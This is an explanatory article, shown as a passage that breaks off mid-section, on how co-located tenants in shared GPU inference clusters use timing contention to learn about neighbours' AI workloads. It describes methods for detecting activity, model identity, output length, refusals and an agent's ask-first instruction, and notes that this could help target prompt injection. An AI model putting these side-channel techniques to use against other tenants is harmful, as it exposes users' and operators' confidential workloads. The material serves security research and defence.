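# Noisy-neighbour resource contention as a side channel in multi-tenant AI inference clusters

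## How tenants share an inference cluster

A multi-tenant inference cluster is a group of servers on which an operator runs trained AI models for many customers at once. A tenant is any customer, user or application that shares this equipment with others it does not trust. Sharing lowers costs, but one tenant's work can slow another's. Cloud engineers call the tenant causing the slowdown a noisy neighbour. Microsoft's *Noisy Neighbor antipattern* presents this as a performance problem in which one tenant uses a disproportionate amount of a pooled resource and the service gets worse for the rest.

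A tenant who times their own work can use the slowdown to tell when a neighbour is busy, and sometimes what kind of work the neighbour is doing. Security researchers call this kind of unintended information leak a side channel. How much it reveals depends on which hardware and software the tenants share.

### Why operators share GPUs

Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive, and a GPU that serves only one model often sits idle. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this waste at Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace. Of 779 models, 94.1% received just 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Each of these GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second on average, while a busy GPU can handle several.

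Unloading idle models has limited benefit because language-model requests take a long time to finish. If each of M models receives requests at random at a rate λ, and a request takes T seconds to serve on average, the expected number of models with at least one request in progress is M(1 − e^(−λT)). With Alibaba's figures (λ of 0.037 requests per second and T of about 17 seconds), nearly half of the models are active at any moment. An operator with 100 such models would need about 47 GPUs to serve a total of only 3.7 requests per second.

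Aegaeon, a system built by Xiang and colleagues, can switch a GPU from one model to another between tokens instead of waiting for a request to finish, so up to seven models can share one GPU. In Alibaba's deployment, which served tens of models, it cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213. Because sharing saves so many GPUs, operators are unlikely to give it up for security reasons alone.

### One request's path through the server

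vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models, and Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through its code as of August 2025. The server splits the incoming text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts the request in a waiting queue. The engine then works in repeated steps. In each step a scheduler selects some requests, the GPU runs the model once for all of them together, and the server collects the new tokens. The selected requests form a batch. New requests can join after any step and finished ones leave, an arrangement that engineers call continuous batching.

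Each request goes through two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens, normally one per step. Both stages save intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that later steps do not have to recompute them. Users experience prefill as the time to first token, which also includes any wait in the queue, and decode as the inter-token latency, which is the gap between one token and the next.

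Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode because the GPU has to read all of the model's weights to produce a single new token. Decode may therefore slow a neighbour that is competing for memory bandwidth much more than prefill does.

vLLM allocates the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt needs two blocks. For a model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers for each key and each value, one block takes about 2 MB, and an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 GB. When free blocks run out, the scheduler either leaves requests waiting or evicts a low-priority request and later redoes the lost work.

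Tenants whose requests share a batch affect each other's latency because every request in the batch waits for the same step to end. A very long prompt could monopolise a step and delay the other requests. Operators limit this delay with chunked prefill, which spreads a long prompt over several steps. vLLM also schedules decode work before it admits new prompts.

Sharing can also speed up a request. With prefix caching, which vLLM turns on by default, the server computes the opening of a prompt once and reuses the stored blocks for any later prompt that begins with the same text, as long as the match covers at least one full block. The later request skips that part of prefill, so its first token arrives sooner.

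### The parts of a GPU that tenants compete for

A GPU does its arithmetic in compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100, a data-centre GPU, has 132 of them. A program on the server's CPU launches a GPU kernel, a function that the GPU spreads across its compute units.

Each compute unit has its own small, fast L1 cache. All of them share a larger L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on the H100 that Gu, Levine and colleagues examined in *Behind Bars*. The compute units reach the GPU's main memory, 80 GB on the same card, over several parallel channels. If one tenant fills the L2 cache with its own data, it pushes out a neighbour's, and the neighbour's next reads have to come from main memory, which takes far longer. If both tenants read heavily from main memory, they also compete for the same channels.

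Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware must convert into physical ones. The conversion is slow, so a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores the most recent results. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, mapped three levels of TLB on NVIDIA's A10: one for each pair of compute units, one for each larger group of units, and one for the whole chip. Two programs with no data in common can still displace each other's entries in the chip-wide TLB.

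Copy engines move data on and off the GPU without occupying the compute units. The data usually travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's CPU and its devices. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster alternative for connecting processors. The version that joins CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper system carries up to 450 GB per second in each direction, according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026). These links matter more when an operator runs prefill and decode on different GPUs, as Xiang and colleagues do, because the KV cache then has to move between them.

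### Levels of sharing

Two tenants can share equipment closely or hardly at all. The table runs from the closest arrangement to the most separate.

| Arrangement | How the tenants' work meets | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| One model server | In the same queue and often the same batch | The scheduler, the KV cache pool and the whole GPU |
| MPS (Multi-Process Service) | At the same time on one GPU | L2 cache, memory bandwidth and capacity, scheduling hardware, sometimes compute units |
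| Time slicing | In turns on the whole GPU | All of the GPU's parts, though not for computation at the same moment |
| vGPU | In turns, from separate virtual machines | Compute units, plus whatever stays in caches and TLBs between turns |
| MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) | At the same time on separate partitions | The power budget and the PCIe link |
| Separate GPUs in one server | At the same time on separate chips | The CPU, host memory, PCIe and sometimes NVLink |
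| Separate servers | Only over the network | Network links, storage and the software that routes requests |

MPS lets several programs run kernels on one GPU at once. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program has its own isolated address space, so one cannot simply read another's memory. Wang and Oswald write in their 2024 survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, that MPS lacks such isolation, while Schieffer and colleagues date the memory protection to NVIDIA's Volta generation of GPUs. An operator can cap the share of compute units each program uses, but the cap does not reserve units for that program, and kernels from two programs may still run on the same unit. A fatal fault in one program also crashes the others on that GPU.

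For this last reason Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. Yet *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) describes it as the preferred way to put several language models on one GPU, because the alternative, MIG, divides memory too coarsely and has a high reconfiguration overhead. Both judgements can hold if a single operator owns all the programs and accepts the risk of shared faults. By default, an MPS server accepts only programs that run under one system account, but the people who send requests to those programs may still be strangers, and the programs still contend for the GPU's resources. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) links this contention to unpredictable delays in the slowest responses, and advises against plain MPS for language-model services where delay matters.

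Time slicing, the default on NVIDIA GPUs, gives each program the whole GPU for a short turn. Kernels from different programs never run simultaneously, although data copies may overlap. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that programs sharing a GPU this way have no memory or fault isolation from each other. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends it for lightly used GPUs, such as those running inference services that idle between requests.

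vGPU applies the same principle to virtual machines. Software on the host server divides the GPU's memory among them and gives each one turns that last milliseconds. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all rent out machines of this type, as Jin and colleagues note. Under the default "best effort" policy, virtual machines compete for processing time, so a busy neighbour directly reduces what is left. A "fixed share" policy gives each machine a constant portion, however many others are running.

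MIG divides the hardware itself, splitting an H100 into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, L2 cache, memory controllers and paths between them. NVIDIA promises predictable speed for each user "even if other tasks are thrashing their own caches." But Schieffer and colleagues found that seven of the smallest instances leave 15% of an H100's compute units unused, and an operator cannot change the layout while programs are running. They also measured interference that MIG does not remove, chiefly power throttling. The instances share one power budget, so heavy work in one can force the GPU to slow down for all. Gu and colleagues also found a leak through the partitioned L2 cache.

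Tenants on separate GPUs in the same server don't compete for caches or compute units on the chip, but their data may still pass through the same host memory and PCIe connections. Tenants on separate servers share much less, though their requests often go through a common entry point. In Aegaeon, for example, a proxy layer distributes requests, and servers fetch models from a remote registry.

A request can be subject to several levels of sharing at once. It may be batched with other tenants' requests in a model server that itself shares a GPU with another model server through MPS. What a tenant can observe depends on how they access the cluster. A tenant who only sends prompts can time the replies, while one who rents part of a GPU can run and time their own kernels.

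### From nuisance to side channel

For example, a shop might run its website on a rented virtual machine while a competitor rents another on the same physical server. The competitor repeatedly reads a block of its own data and times each read. While the shop's site is quiet, the data stays in the processor's cache and the reads are fast. When visitors arrive, the shop's machine loads pages into the same cache and pushes the competitor's data out. The competitor's reads slow down, so it learns that the shop is busy without seeing the shop's data.

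Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested whether one virtual machine on Amazon's cloud could detect traffic to another on the same server. They requested a 3 MB page from one machine at 0, 50, 100 and 200 requests per minute and timed memory reads on the other. The average read time rose clearly with the traffic. Both machines belonged to the researchers, who concluded only that an attacker might be able to estimate traffic in some cases.

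Researchers call the shop the victim, the competitor the observer, and the repeated timed read a probe. The slowed reads form a contention channel, a side channel in which the victim's activity slows the observer or displaces the observer's data. Some contention channels need both parties to use a resource at the same time, as when two programs compete for the same link. Others depend on what the victim leaves behind in a cache or TLB. Jin and colleagues point out that only the second kind works between vGPU machines, because these never run at the same time.

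A reuse channel speeds up the observer's response, rather than slowing it as contention does, because the victim's data is already stored. Prefix caching can create one, since a quick first token suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025) describes a similar channel on ordinary servers, where the system keeps a single copy of identical memory pages and timing reveals which pages are common to several tenants. Reuse can confirm a guess about the content itself, while contention mostly reveals how heavily a neighbour is using the hardware and when.

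A covert channel uses the same physical effects as a side channel, but one program deliberately creates a pattern of load for another to read. Researchers often measure covert channels to find out how much information a shared resource can carry, since a side channel, where nobody is trying to send anything, will usually carry less.

### History: 2009 and 2018

The Amazon experiments date from 2009 and did not involve GPUs, but they gave later research its two-step outline, in which an attacker first gets onto the same machine as the target and then extracts information. Ristenpart and colleagues also built covert channels between their own machines. A channel through the CPU cache carried only about 0.2 bits per second, or one byte every 40 seconds, and an unoptimised one through the memory bus carried 0.006 bits per second. They argued that coarse measurements of load reveal little but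 are more robust in a noisy cloud than the precise ones needed to steal encryption keys.

In 2018 Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, in *Rendered Insecure*, presented what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. They thought classic cache attacks were "virtually impossible" there, because thousands of threads run at once over small caches and an observer can hardly tell which thread displaced a given item. They therefore used aggregate measurements: the amount of free GPU memory, which any program could query; the GPU's performance counters, which tally events such as memory reads; and the time the observer's own operations took.

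Researchers at UC Riverside identified the websites a user visited, captured the timing of keystrokes in a password box, and recovered the internal structure of a neural network that another program was running. In the last attack, a machine-learning classifier used traces from the performance counters to infer details such as the number of neurons in a layer (UC Riverside, 2018). NVIDIA said it would publish a patch to let administrators block ordinary programs from the counters.

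The neural-network result is the most relevant to inference clusters, but also the most dated. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's profiling tool, which reads such counters, now typically requires privileged access, and that security-sensitive systems disable it entirely. Later researchers also carried out the kind of GPU cache attack that the 2018 paper had ruled out, and Jin and colleagues did the same with TLBs between virtual machines, using only timing.

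## How an observer turns delay into information

An observer learns little from one slow reading, because a neighbour, a background task or the observer's own program could have caused it. Researchers therefore collect long series of timings and process them in much the same order whichever part of the hardware they study. They time a probe, measure its speed when the neighbour is idle, correct for drift, split the record into separate requests, and compare each request with examples they recorded earlier, and any of these steps can go wrong.

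### From timings to a guess

The observer times a probe, which must be an operation that a neighbour can slow down. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly read host memory from one GPU while a language model ran on another GPU in the same server. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues timed a trivial GPU kernel while another program took turns on the same GPU. Either way, the observer gets a trace, a list of delays in the order they occurred, without reading any of the victim's data.

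The observer then needs a baseline, the probe's normal speed while the neighbour is idle. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a read took about 872 nanoseconds at baseline and only about 6 nanoseconds longer while the model was generating text. Noise in a single reading can hide a gap that small, so they combined many readings before looking for a difference. A tenant who arrives on a server that is already busy may never see a quiet period in which to measure a baseline.

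The baseline also moves over time. On the same workstation it drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, far more than the effect of the model. Song and colleagues could cancel this drift by measuring the idle and active conditions back to back, but only because they could switch the victim on and off. A real observer can only compare each reading with their own recent ones. Under this restriction, a detector that Song and colleagues calibrated on ten requests caught nine of the next ten. It worked less well on slow models, and one with 7 billion parameters that took about 1.3 seconds per token was almost undetectable. They attribute this to the model's thinly spread memory traffic and to drift during its long responses.

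Next, the observer has to decide where one request ends and another begins. Song and colleagues marked a request as starting when the delay stayed above the baseline and as ending when it fell back. Across three models, this worked on six of nine new runs. In the others, the detector either merged several requests or split single requests into fragments. It merged requests a second or less apart, and when the model served two at a time, the detector found only two separate stretches of activity in sixty requests. This seriously limits the method on shared inference servers, because continuous batching overlaps requests on purpose. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem between MIG instances. When a batch contains more than one request, an observer may see responses end at different times but can't tell which prompt each one belonged to.

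Once the trace is split, the observer measures features of each piece. The simplest is duration. Another is rhythm, which Gu and colleagues used to tell prefill from decode, because prefill runs longer kernels at wider intervals while decode launches short ones in quick succession. Both features can have more than one cause. For example, a response can take a long time because it is long or because the server is overloaded.

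Finally, the observer matches those features against traces they collected in advance, usually by running the candidate models or settings themselves. Song and colleagues fitted a relationship between duration and output length on one run of a model and applied it to a new run. Gu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise which of 20 language models had produced a trace. The observer can't identify a model they haven't profiled, and profiling conditions have to resemble those during the attack.

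Kim and colleagues tested how much that resemblance matters by trying to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks a victim was training while other programs ran in the background. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a network with how many of that network's runs it catches. The score averaged 85.87% when the number of background programs was the same in profiling and attack, and 67.67% when the number differed. It fell to 50.16% when they profiled with one background program and attacked with three. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so the worst case still leaked information, but the observer would often name the wrong network.

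Measuring can also disturb the victim. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) inferred which of two instructions an AI agent was following by timing their own kernels on the agent's GPU. Their probing raised the agent's median response time from about 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Probing less often reduced the slowdown but cut accuracy to 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues' memory reads, by contrast, did not measurably slow the observed model.

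### Stateless and stateful contention

*Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021), a paper on the link between a CPU's cores, calls a channel stateless if it works only while the victim is using the shared resource, and stateful if it relies on what the victim leaves behind. To use a stateful channel, the observer first puts the resource into a known condition, for example by filling a cache with their own data, then lets the victim run and checks what changed.

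*Volcano* (2021) also divides hardware into stateless and stateful resources. Buses and on-chip networks are stateless because a transfer uses bandwidth but leaves nothing behind. Caches, TLBs and row buffers are stateful. A row buffer holds the most recently opened row of data in a memory chip.

Stateless and stateful contention can both occur under MPS, where programs share the L2 cache and run at the same time. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports that a single small group of threads can slow a neighbour's kernel by tens to hundreds of times when both run on the same compute unit. Inside a single model server, requests in the same batch delay each other, which is stateless contention, and requests affect later ones through the KV cache, which is stateful.

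vGPU machines take turns on the GPU, so only stateful channels work between them. Jin and colleagues explain that these channels are imprecise because a graphics program can touch so many parts of a TLB in one turn that knowing whether it used a given part reveals little. A large workload can overwhelm the data caches even more easily, which is one reason they chose to study TLBs.

Ordinary time slicing fits the distinction less neatly. Programs take turns, yet Kim and colleagues obtained a signal without relying on any cache or bus. If the observer's kernel has not finished when its turn ends, its measured time includes the neighbour's turn. The contention is stateless because the neighbour leaves nothing behind, but the two programs compete for time on the GPU.

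Under MIG, Gu and colleagues confirmed that one instance cannot push another's data out of the L2 cache. They found a leak in memory reads, which slowed briefly while a neighbour launched kernels. Song and colleagues found a signal between separate GPUs that also lasted only while the victim was moving data.

### What a trace can reveal

Researchers have used these delays to infer several kinds of secret about AI workloads.

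| Secret | What reveals it | What can prevent the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Delay above the baseline | Traffic that is too light or too bursty |
| Model identity | Rhythm of kernel launches | A model the observer never profiled |
| Prompt length | Duration of prefill | A prefill too short to measure |
| Output length | Duration of decode | Overlapping requests |
| Refusal | An unusually short response | A model whose refusals are not shorter than its answers |
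| Routing inside a model | Small differences in processing time | Software that runs the same kernels whatever the route |

Some of these inferences are indirect. Song and colleagues detected short responses and treated them as refusals, because some models decline a request in one sentence but answer in several paragraphs. Mistral-7B answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length, so an observer could infer nothing from its timing.

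Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. Some serving software runs each chosen expert separately, so the choice affects how long the GPU takes. Fu and colleagues used this to tell whether an agent's instructions required it to ask permission before a consequential action or let it go ahead. The server had processed and cached the instructions before the measurement began, and the remaining text was identical under both settings, but the cached instructions still influenced which experts ran. The observer identified the right setting in 1,093 of 1,200 cases, and in 302 of 340 where the agent made the same decision under both settings.

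Even here, the observer chose between two known settings and did not recover the wording of the instructions. Contention usually reveals this kind of metadata because most of a model's work does not depend on the particular words. A model without mixture-of-experts layers runs nearly the same sequence of calculations for every token, so two prompts of equal length load the hardware in almost the same way.

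The measurement is also coarse. According to *RollingCache* (2024), an observer who shares memory with the victim may be able to identify the exact cache line (the small block of data a cache stores as a unit) that the victim used. An observer who relies on contention learns only which cache set the victim used, and a set is a group of slots that many addresses share. In a controlled test by Song and colleagues, one reading carried 0.86 bits about how much memory the victim was using, out of a possible 2.32. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits.

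An observer can sometimes recover text and other exact data, however. In some encryption programs, the secret key determines which memory addresses the program reads, so timing can expose the key. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* reports the recovery of a complete 128-bit encryption key. Fu and colleagues also cite MoEcho, an earlier attack on mixture-of-experts models that recovered users' prompts and responses. MoEcho used CPU caches and the GPU's performance counters, which give a more detailed view than timing one's own kernels.

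### How researchers score an inference

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows how many real events the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises as its threshold changes. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An observer can also use a detector with an AUC well below 0.5 by reversing its rule, which turns 0.29 into 0.71.

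Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one class is common. In one of Song and colleagues' traces, the model was active 76.3% of the time, so a detector that always output "active" would have an accuracy of 76.3% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Fu and colleagues also count a failure to decide as an error, so an observer cannot raise its score by skipping hard cases.

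For quantities such as output length, Song and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. If n requests all have different lengths, and d is the gap between a request's true rank and its estimated rank, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A correlation of 1 means that the observer put every request in the right order, and values near 0 mean that the estimated order has little to do with the true one. Song and colleagues reached 0.99 when they set the output lengths themselves and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could stop on its own. These figures cover only runs in which the observer separated the requests successfully. A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimated token counts were right. When the task was to sort responses into short, medium and long, the timing method did no better on most models than a crude measure of how busy the GPU was.

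Channel capacity measures how much information a covert channel can carry once the cost of correcting errors is taken into account. If a sender transmits R bits per second and the receiver gets a fraction e of them wrong, the capacity is

C = R(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the uncertainty that errors leave about each bit. It is 0 when there are no errors and 1 when half the bits are wrong, which is no better than guessing. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1.

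Song and colleagues' covert channel through host memory had an error rate of 0.5% at 50 bits per second. The binary entropy H(0.005) is about 0.045, so the capacity was 50 × 0.955, or about 48 bits per second. At 100 bits per second the error rate rose to about 9%. H(0.09) is about 0.436, so the capacity was 100 × 0.564, or about 56 bits per second. Doubling the transmission speed therefore raised the capacity by less than a fifth.

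*Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) notes that a covert channel's capacity is an upper limit for the side channel that uses the same mechanism. But a published rate is not a guaranteed limit on leakage, because researchers measure what a particular prototype achieves, and a better design might carry more.

### When the secret is rare

A detector can score well in a test and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if the event it detects is rare in practice. Song and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5% for detecting refusals, but they measured it on 44 prompts split evenly between refusals and answers, and real traffic is unlikely to be split evenly.

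Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests and a detector is right 95.5% of the time on both refusals and answers. Out of 10,000 requests, the model refuses 200 and answers 9,800. The detector catches 191 of the refusals, but it also mislabels 4.5% of the answers, or 441, as refusals. Only 191 of the 632 requests it labels as refusals, about 30%, are actually refusals.

The same calculation with 82% accuracy, the better of two results for a larger model, gives 164 correct flags and 1,764 false ones, so fewer than 9% of the flags are correct. An observer could still use the 95.5% detector to narrow a list, since a flagged request is about 15 times as likely to be a refusal as a random one, but could not safely conclude that a particular request was refused.

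In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) constructed a dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100. They found that a classifier's ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated, could look excellent even when its precision, the share of its positive calls that were right, was too low for many security uses.

### Why laboratory scores run high

In controlled tests, Song and colleagues had a victim transfer data at a constant 4 GB per second, either spread over many pages of host memory or confined to a few. They could tell the two conditions apart with an AUC of 1.000. They knew when each condition applied, so the score shows only that the two sets of readings differ. An observer without that knowledge also has to find the active periods, choose a threshold beforehand and cope with drift. Song and colleagues therefore treat an AUC computed with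 known active and idle windows as an upper bound on what a passive observer can achieve.

In their test with a real language model, the AUC for telling active intervals from idle ones was 0.888. When they set the detector's threshold on the first ten requests and tested it on the next ten, the AUC was 0.824 and the balanced accuracy 0.885. Mixing earlier and later requests in both sets inflated the result to 0.956, because the calibration data then contained the same drift as the test data.

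Arp and colleagues call this kind of error temporal snooping, in which the researcher ignores the order of events and trains a model on data from later than the events it is tested on. Choosing a threshold on the test data also inflates results. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten such pitfalls and found at least three in every paper.

In their largest study, Fu and colleagues fixed the method before collecting the data and committed to their predictions before seeing the answers. They reached a balanced accuracy of 94.17% on their main test. But their observer knew the two possible settings, the exact task and the order of the requests, had profiled both settings on the same GPU, and analysed the whole trace afterwards. No other tenant was using that part of the GPU. An observer who lacked any of these advantages would probably do worse, but they did not measure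 by how much.

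## Leakage between programs on one unpartitioned GPU

Programs that share an undivided GPU can take turns on the whole chip, through time slicing or vGPU, or run at the same time through MPS. When they take turns, an observer can still measure how long a neighbour's turn lasted and check what the neighbour pushed out of the chip's caches and TLBs, even though the two programs never compete for a cache or a memory channel at the same moment.

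### The length of a neighbour's turn

NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how long each program's turn on the GPU lasts under time slicing, so Kim and colleagues measured the turns with a GPU kernel that runs an empty loop. They lengthened the loop in small steps and timed it at each length, once alone on the GPU and once beside a program that kept multiplying matrices.

The two timings matched as long as the loop needed less than about 2 milliseconds, because it finished within a single turn. At 2.1 milliseconds they diverged, because the loop needed a second turn and its measured time included the neighbour's turn in between. The loop appeared to take about 2 milliseconds longer, while the neighbour's matrix kernel took 1.8 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues attributed the 0.2-millisecond difference to measurement overhead. They found the same limit of about 2 milliseconds on three generations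 of NVIDIA graphics cards.

Two milliseconds is only a maximum, however. A program whose kernel needs half a millisecond uses a turn of about half a millisecond, and then the scheduler moves on. If the observer's loop lasts slightly longer than one full turn, each run of it catches one of the neighbour's turns in the middle:

measured time ≈ loop time + neighbour's turn + 0.2 ms.

The observer knows the loop time, so it can work out the length of the neighbour's turn from the reading. The reading is less exact when the neighbour's kernel runs past the limit, because the scheduler then splits the kernel across turns. For example, a 3-millisecond kernel becomes one turn of about 2.1 milliseconds and another of about 0.9, and the observer may catch either.

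The loop uses almost no memory or cache, so the usual defences against GPU side channels, such as partitioning the cache or restricting access to performance counters, have little effect on it.

Kim and colleagues call the method TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. They first tried it on the 20 image-recognition networks described above, without any background programs. The networks came from three families, and a classifier learned to tell them apart using the turn lengths recorded while each network trained on 4,000 photographs. Small differences in design were visible. For example, VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its characteristic run of long turns covered more readings.

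The classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.40% across the three cards. The average was 94.80% when the victim trained on the same photographs that the researchers had used for profiling, and 94.00% when the photographs were new. The turn lengths therefore depend mostly on the structure of the network, so an observer can learn more from them about the model than about its training data.

The score fell when the number of background programs differed between profiling and attack, to 50.16% in the worst case. A smaller mismatch lowered it less, and a classifier trained with three background programs still scored 78.28% when tested with two. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer could estimate the background load with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool and adapt, but they did not test this.

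Training is also an easier target than inference. It repeats the same calculation over many passes through the data, so an observer who fails on one pass can try again on the next. An inference request may last a second and never be repeated.

The predecessor of this work is *Leaky DNN* (2020), by Wei and colleagues. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels, describes it as inferring the types and order of a network's layers from delays that arise when the GPU switches between programs. According to a more specific account by Kim and colleagues, the attack read NVIDIA's performance counters and used time slicing to sample them more often. NVIDIA had by then limited the counters to privileged users, so Wei and colleagues installed an older, unpatched driver in their own virtual machine. They then recovered design settings of three networks training in another virtual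 machine on the same GPU.

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH needs no counters and no old driver, but it gives less detail, only one name from a list of 20. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against the theft of model weights, leaves attacks based on switching out of its scope because they typically leak indirect information under strong assumptions about scheduling. That describes the training results fairly, but they left open whether anyone could learn finer detail from a model that was answering requests.

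### Inferring an agent's instructions during inference

Fu and colleagues adapted Kim and colleagues' published code to test this. In their PolicySniff experiments, described above, a neighbour inferred whether an AI agent was instructed to ask before taking a consequential action or to act first. The instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text an operator places before every request.

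Both versions contained the same words in opposite roles and had the same number of tokens. The server had already cached the instruction and the task text was identical, so any timing difference had to come from how the model handled the same words in a different context.

The model was Qwen3-30B, which uses a mixture of experts. As it processes each token of the task, it attends to the cached keys and values of the instruction, so the token's activations depend on the instruction. A router in each layer uses those activations to pick a few experts for the token. A different instruction may therefore change which experts the router picks and how many experts the tokens are spread over.

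Fu and colleagues ran the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs each chosen expert separately. Using more experts required more launches and more time on the GPU, so the neighbour recorded a longer stretch of delayed readings.

Fu and colleagues checked this explanation against the model's routing records, which the observer never saw. In all 24 tasks of their first experiment, the instruction that activated more distinct experts also took longer, and the difference in expert count had a correlation of 0.78 with the difference in time across tasks. Requests under the ask-first instruction finished 82.6 milliseconds sooner on average. The researchers call the link between routing and timing an association because they did not change the routing in the running model while holding everything else constant.

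They came closer to a causal test by recording the routing of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and replaying it as bursts of memory traffic on a programmable chip while another circuit timed its own transfers over the same path. Both instructions produced the same total traffic, but the observing circuit still identified the instruction 80.56% of the time, compared with 53.89% when it used a separate path. The pattern of bursts within a request therefore carries information even when the totals are equal. The replay doesn't measure how strong that signal would be on a live GPU.

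On live GPUs, they ran three experiments:

| Experiment | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whole A100, full-precision weights, 24 tasks | 46 of 48 decisions correct |
| Second | Compressed weights, predictions fixed before the answers were revealed | 47 of 48 correct |
| Third | Compressed weights, 120 scenarios covering six kinds of action | 94.17% balanced accuracy |

The first experiment used only the duration of each request. For each decision, the observer averaged the durations of two requests and chose the instruction whose profiled duration was closer to that average. An identical observer on the other GPU in the server detected no activity. Even when the researchers gave it the true start times, it was right in 21 of 48 cases, which is no better than guessing.

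In the other two experiments, the agent and the observer shared one MIG instance, which for this purpose is a smaller undivided GPU. The third experiment, the large study described above, is the strongest evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.42% to 97.50%.

The observer had profiled the exact task under both instructions. Without those profiles the comparison would probably fail, since two different tasks can easily differ in duration by more than the effect of the instruction. Fu and colleagues argue that an observer could realistically know this much about some agents, because the approval settings of agent frameworks are public, as are the definitions of some workflows.

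Other conditions are harder to find in a working service. Requests arrived one at a time, with pauses of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds between them in the first experiment, and no third tenant used the GPU. The method accepted a recording only if it found exactly 96 separate stretches of activity, one for each request. A server that batches requests would merge these stretches. The agent's operator would also have to overlook the slowdown from the probing.

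The choice of serving software may matter more than any of this. Many inference servers use fused kernels, which handle all the chosen experts in one fixed sequence of launches. Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM with fused kernels and saw the same 216 kernel launches in each of 360 decode steps. That removes the most obvious route for the leak, but it doesn't prove that fused kernels stop the attack, because the profile covered decode and the attack observed prefill. They also tried to prevent the leak by padding the work and by moving the rule out of the prompt.

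Fu and colleagues point out that knowing which agents act without asking would help an attacker choose targets for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. They did not test whether such attacks succeed more often with this knowledge.

### What one virtual machine leaves in the TLB

Virtual machines on a vGPU also take turns, and a program in one can estimate how long the other ran. Jin and colleagues noticed that when another machine has had a turn, the GPU's clock jumps forward between two steps of a loop by approximately the length of that turn. Turn lengths varied considerably under the default best-effort policy but hardly at all under the equal-share and fixed-share policies, where they would reveal little.

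Jin and colleagues therefore studied the traces that the other machine left in the chip-wide TLB of NVIDIA's A10. Simple arithmetic shows one reason they preferred the TLB to the L2 data cache.

The A10's L2 cache holds 6 MB. A program that reads a few megabytes during its turn can replace almost everything in the cache, and a turn typically lasts long enough to read far more. The observer then finds none of their own data in the cache each time and learns only that another program ran.

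The TLB has 2,048 entries, arranged in 256 sets of eight. With the 64 KB memory pages that graphics programs use, each entry covers 1 MB of addresses, so the whole TLB covers 2 GB. A neighbour has to touch memory across a far wider range to fill the TLB.

There were two more reasons to target the TLB rather than the data cache. Other researchers had already worked out which addresses map to which TLB sets in 2023, while uncovering a TLB flaw in MIG, but nobody had fully worked out the equivalent mapping for the data cache. Programs under vGPU also kept the same virtual addresses from one run to the next, even with the security feature that normally shuffles them, so a given program left a similar pattern each time it ran.

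The attack uses Prime+Probe, the stateful method described above. The observer fills the TLB with their own translations, waits for the neighbour's machine to take its turn, then reads the same addresses again. A slow read means that the neighbour displaced one of the translations.

Under vGPU, ordinary compute programs can only use 2 MB pages, so an observer would need a 64 GB address range to fill any chosen part of the TLB. A virtual machine on an A10 usually has between 4 and 12 GB. Jin and colleagues found a way to obtain smaller pages, which reduced the requirement to 2 GB.

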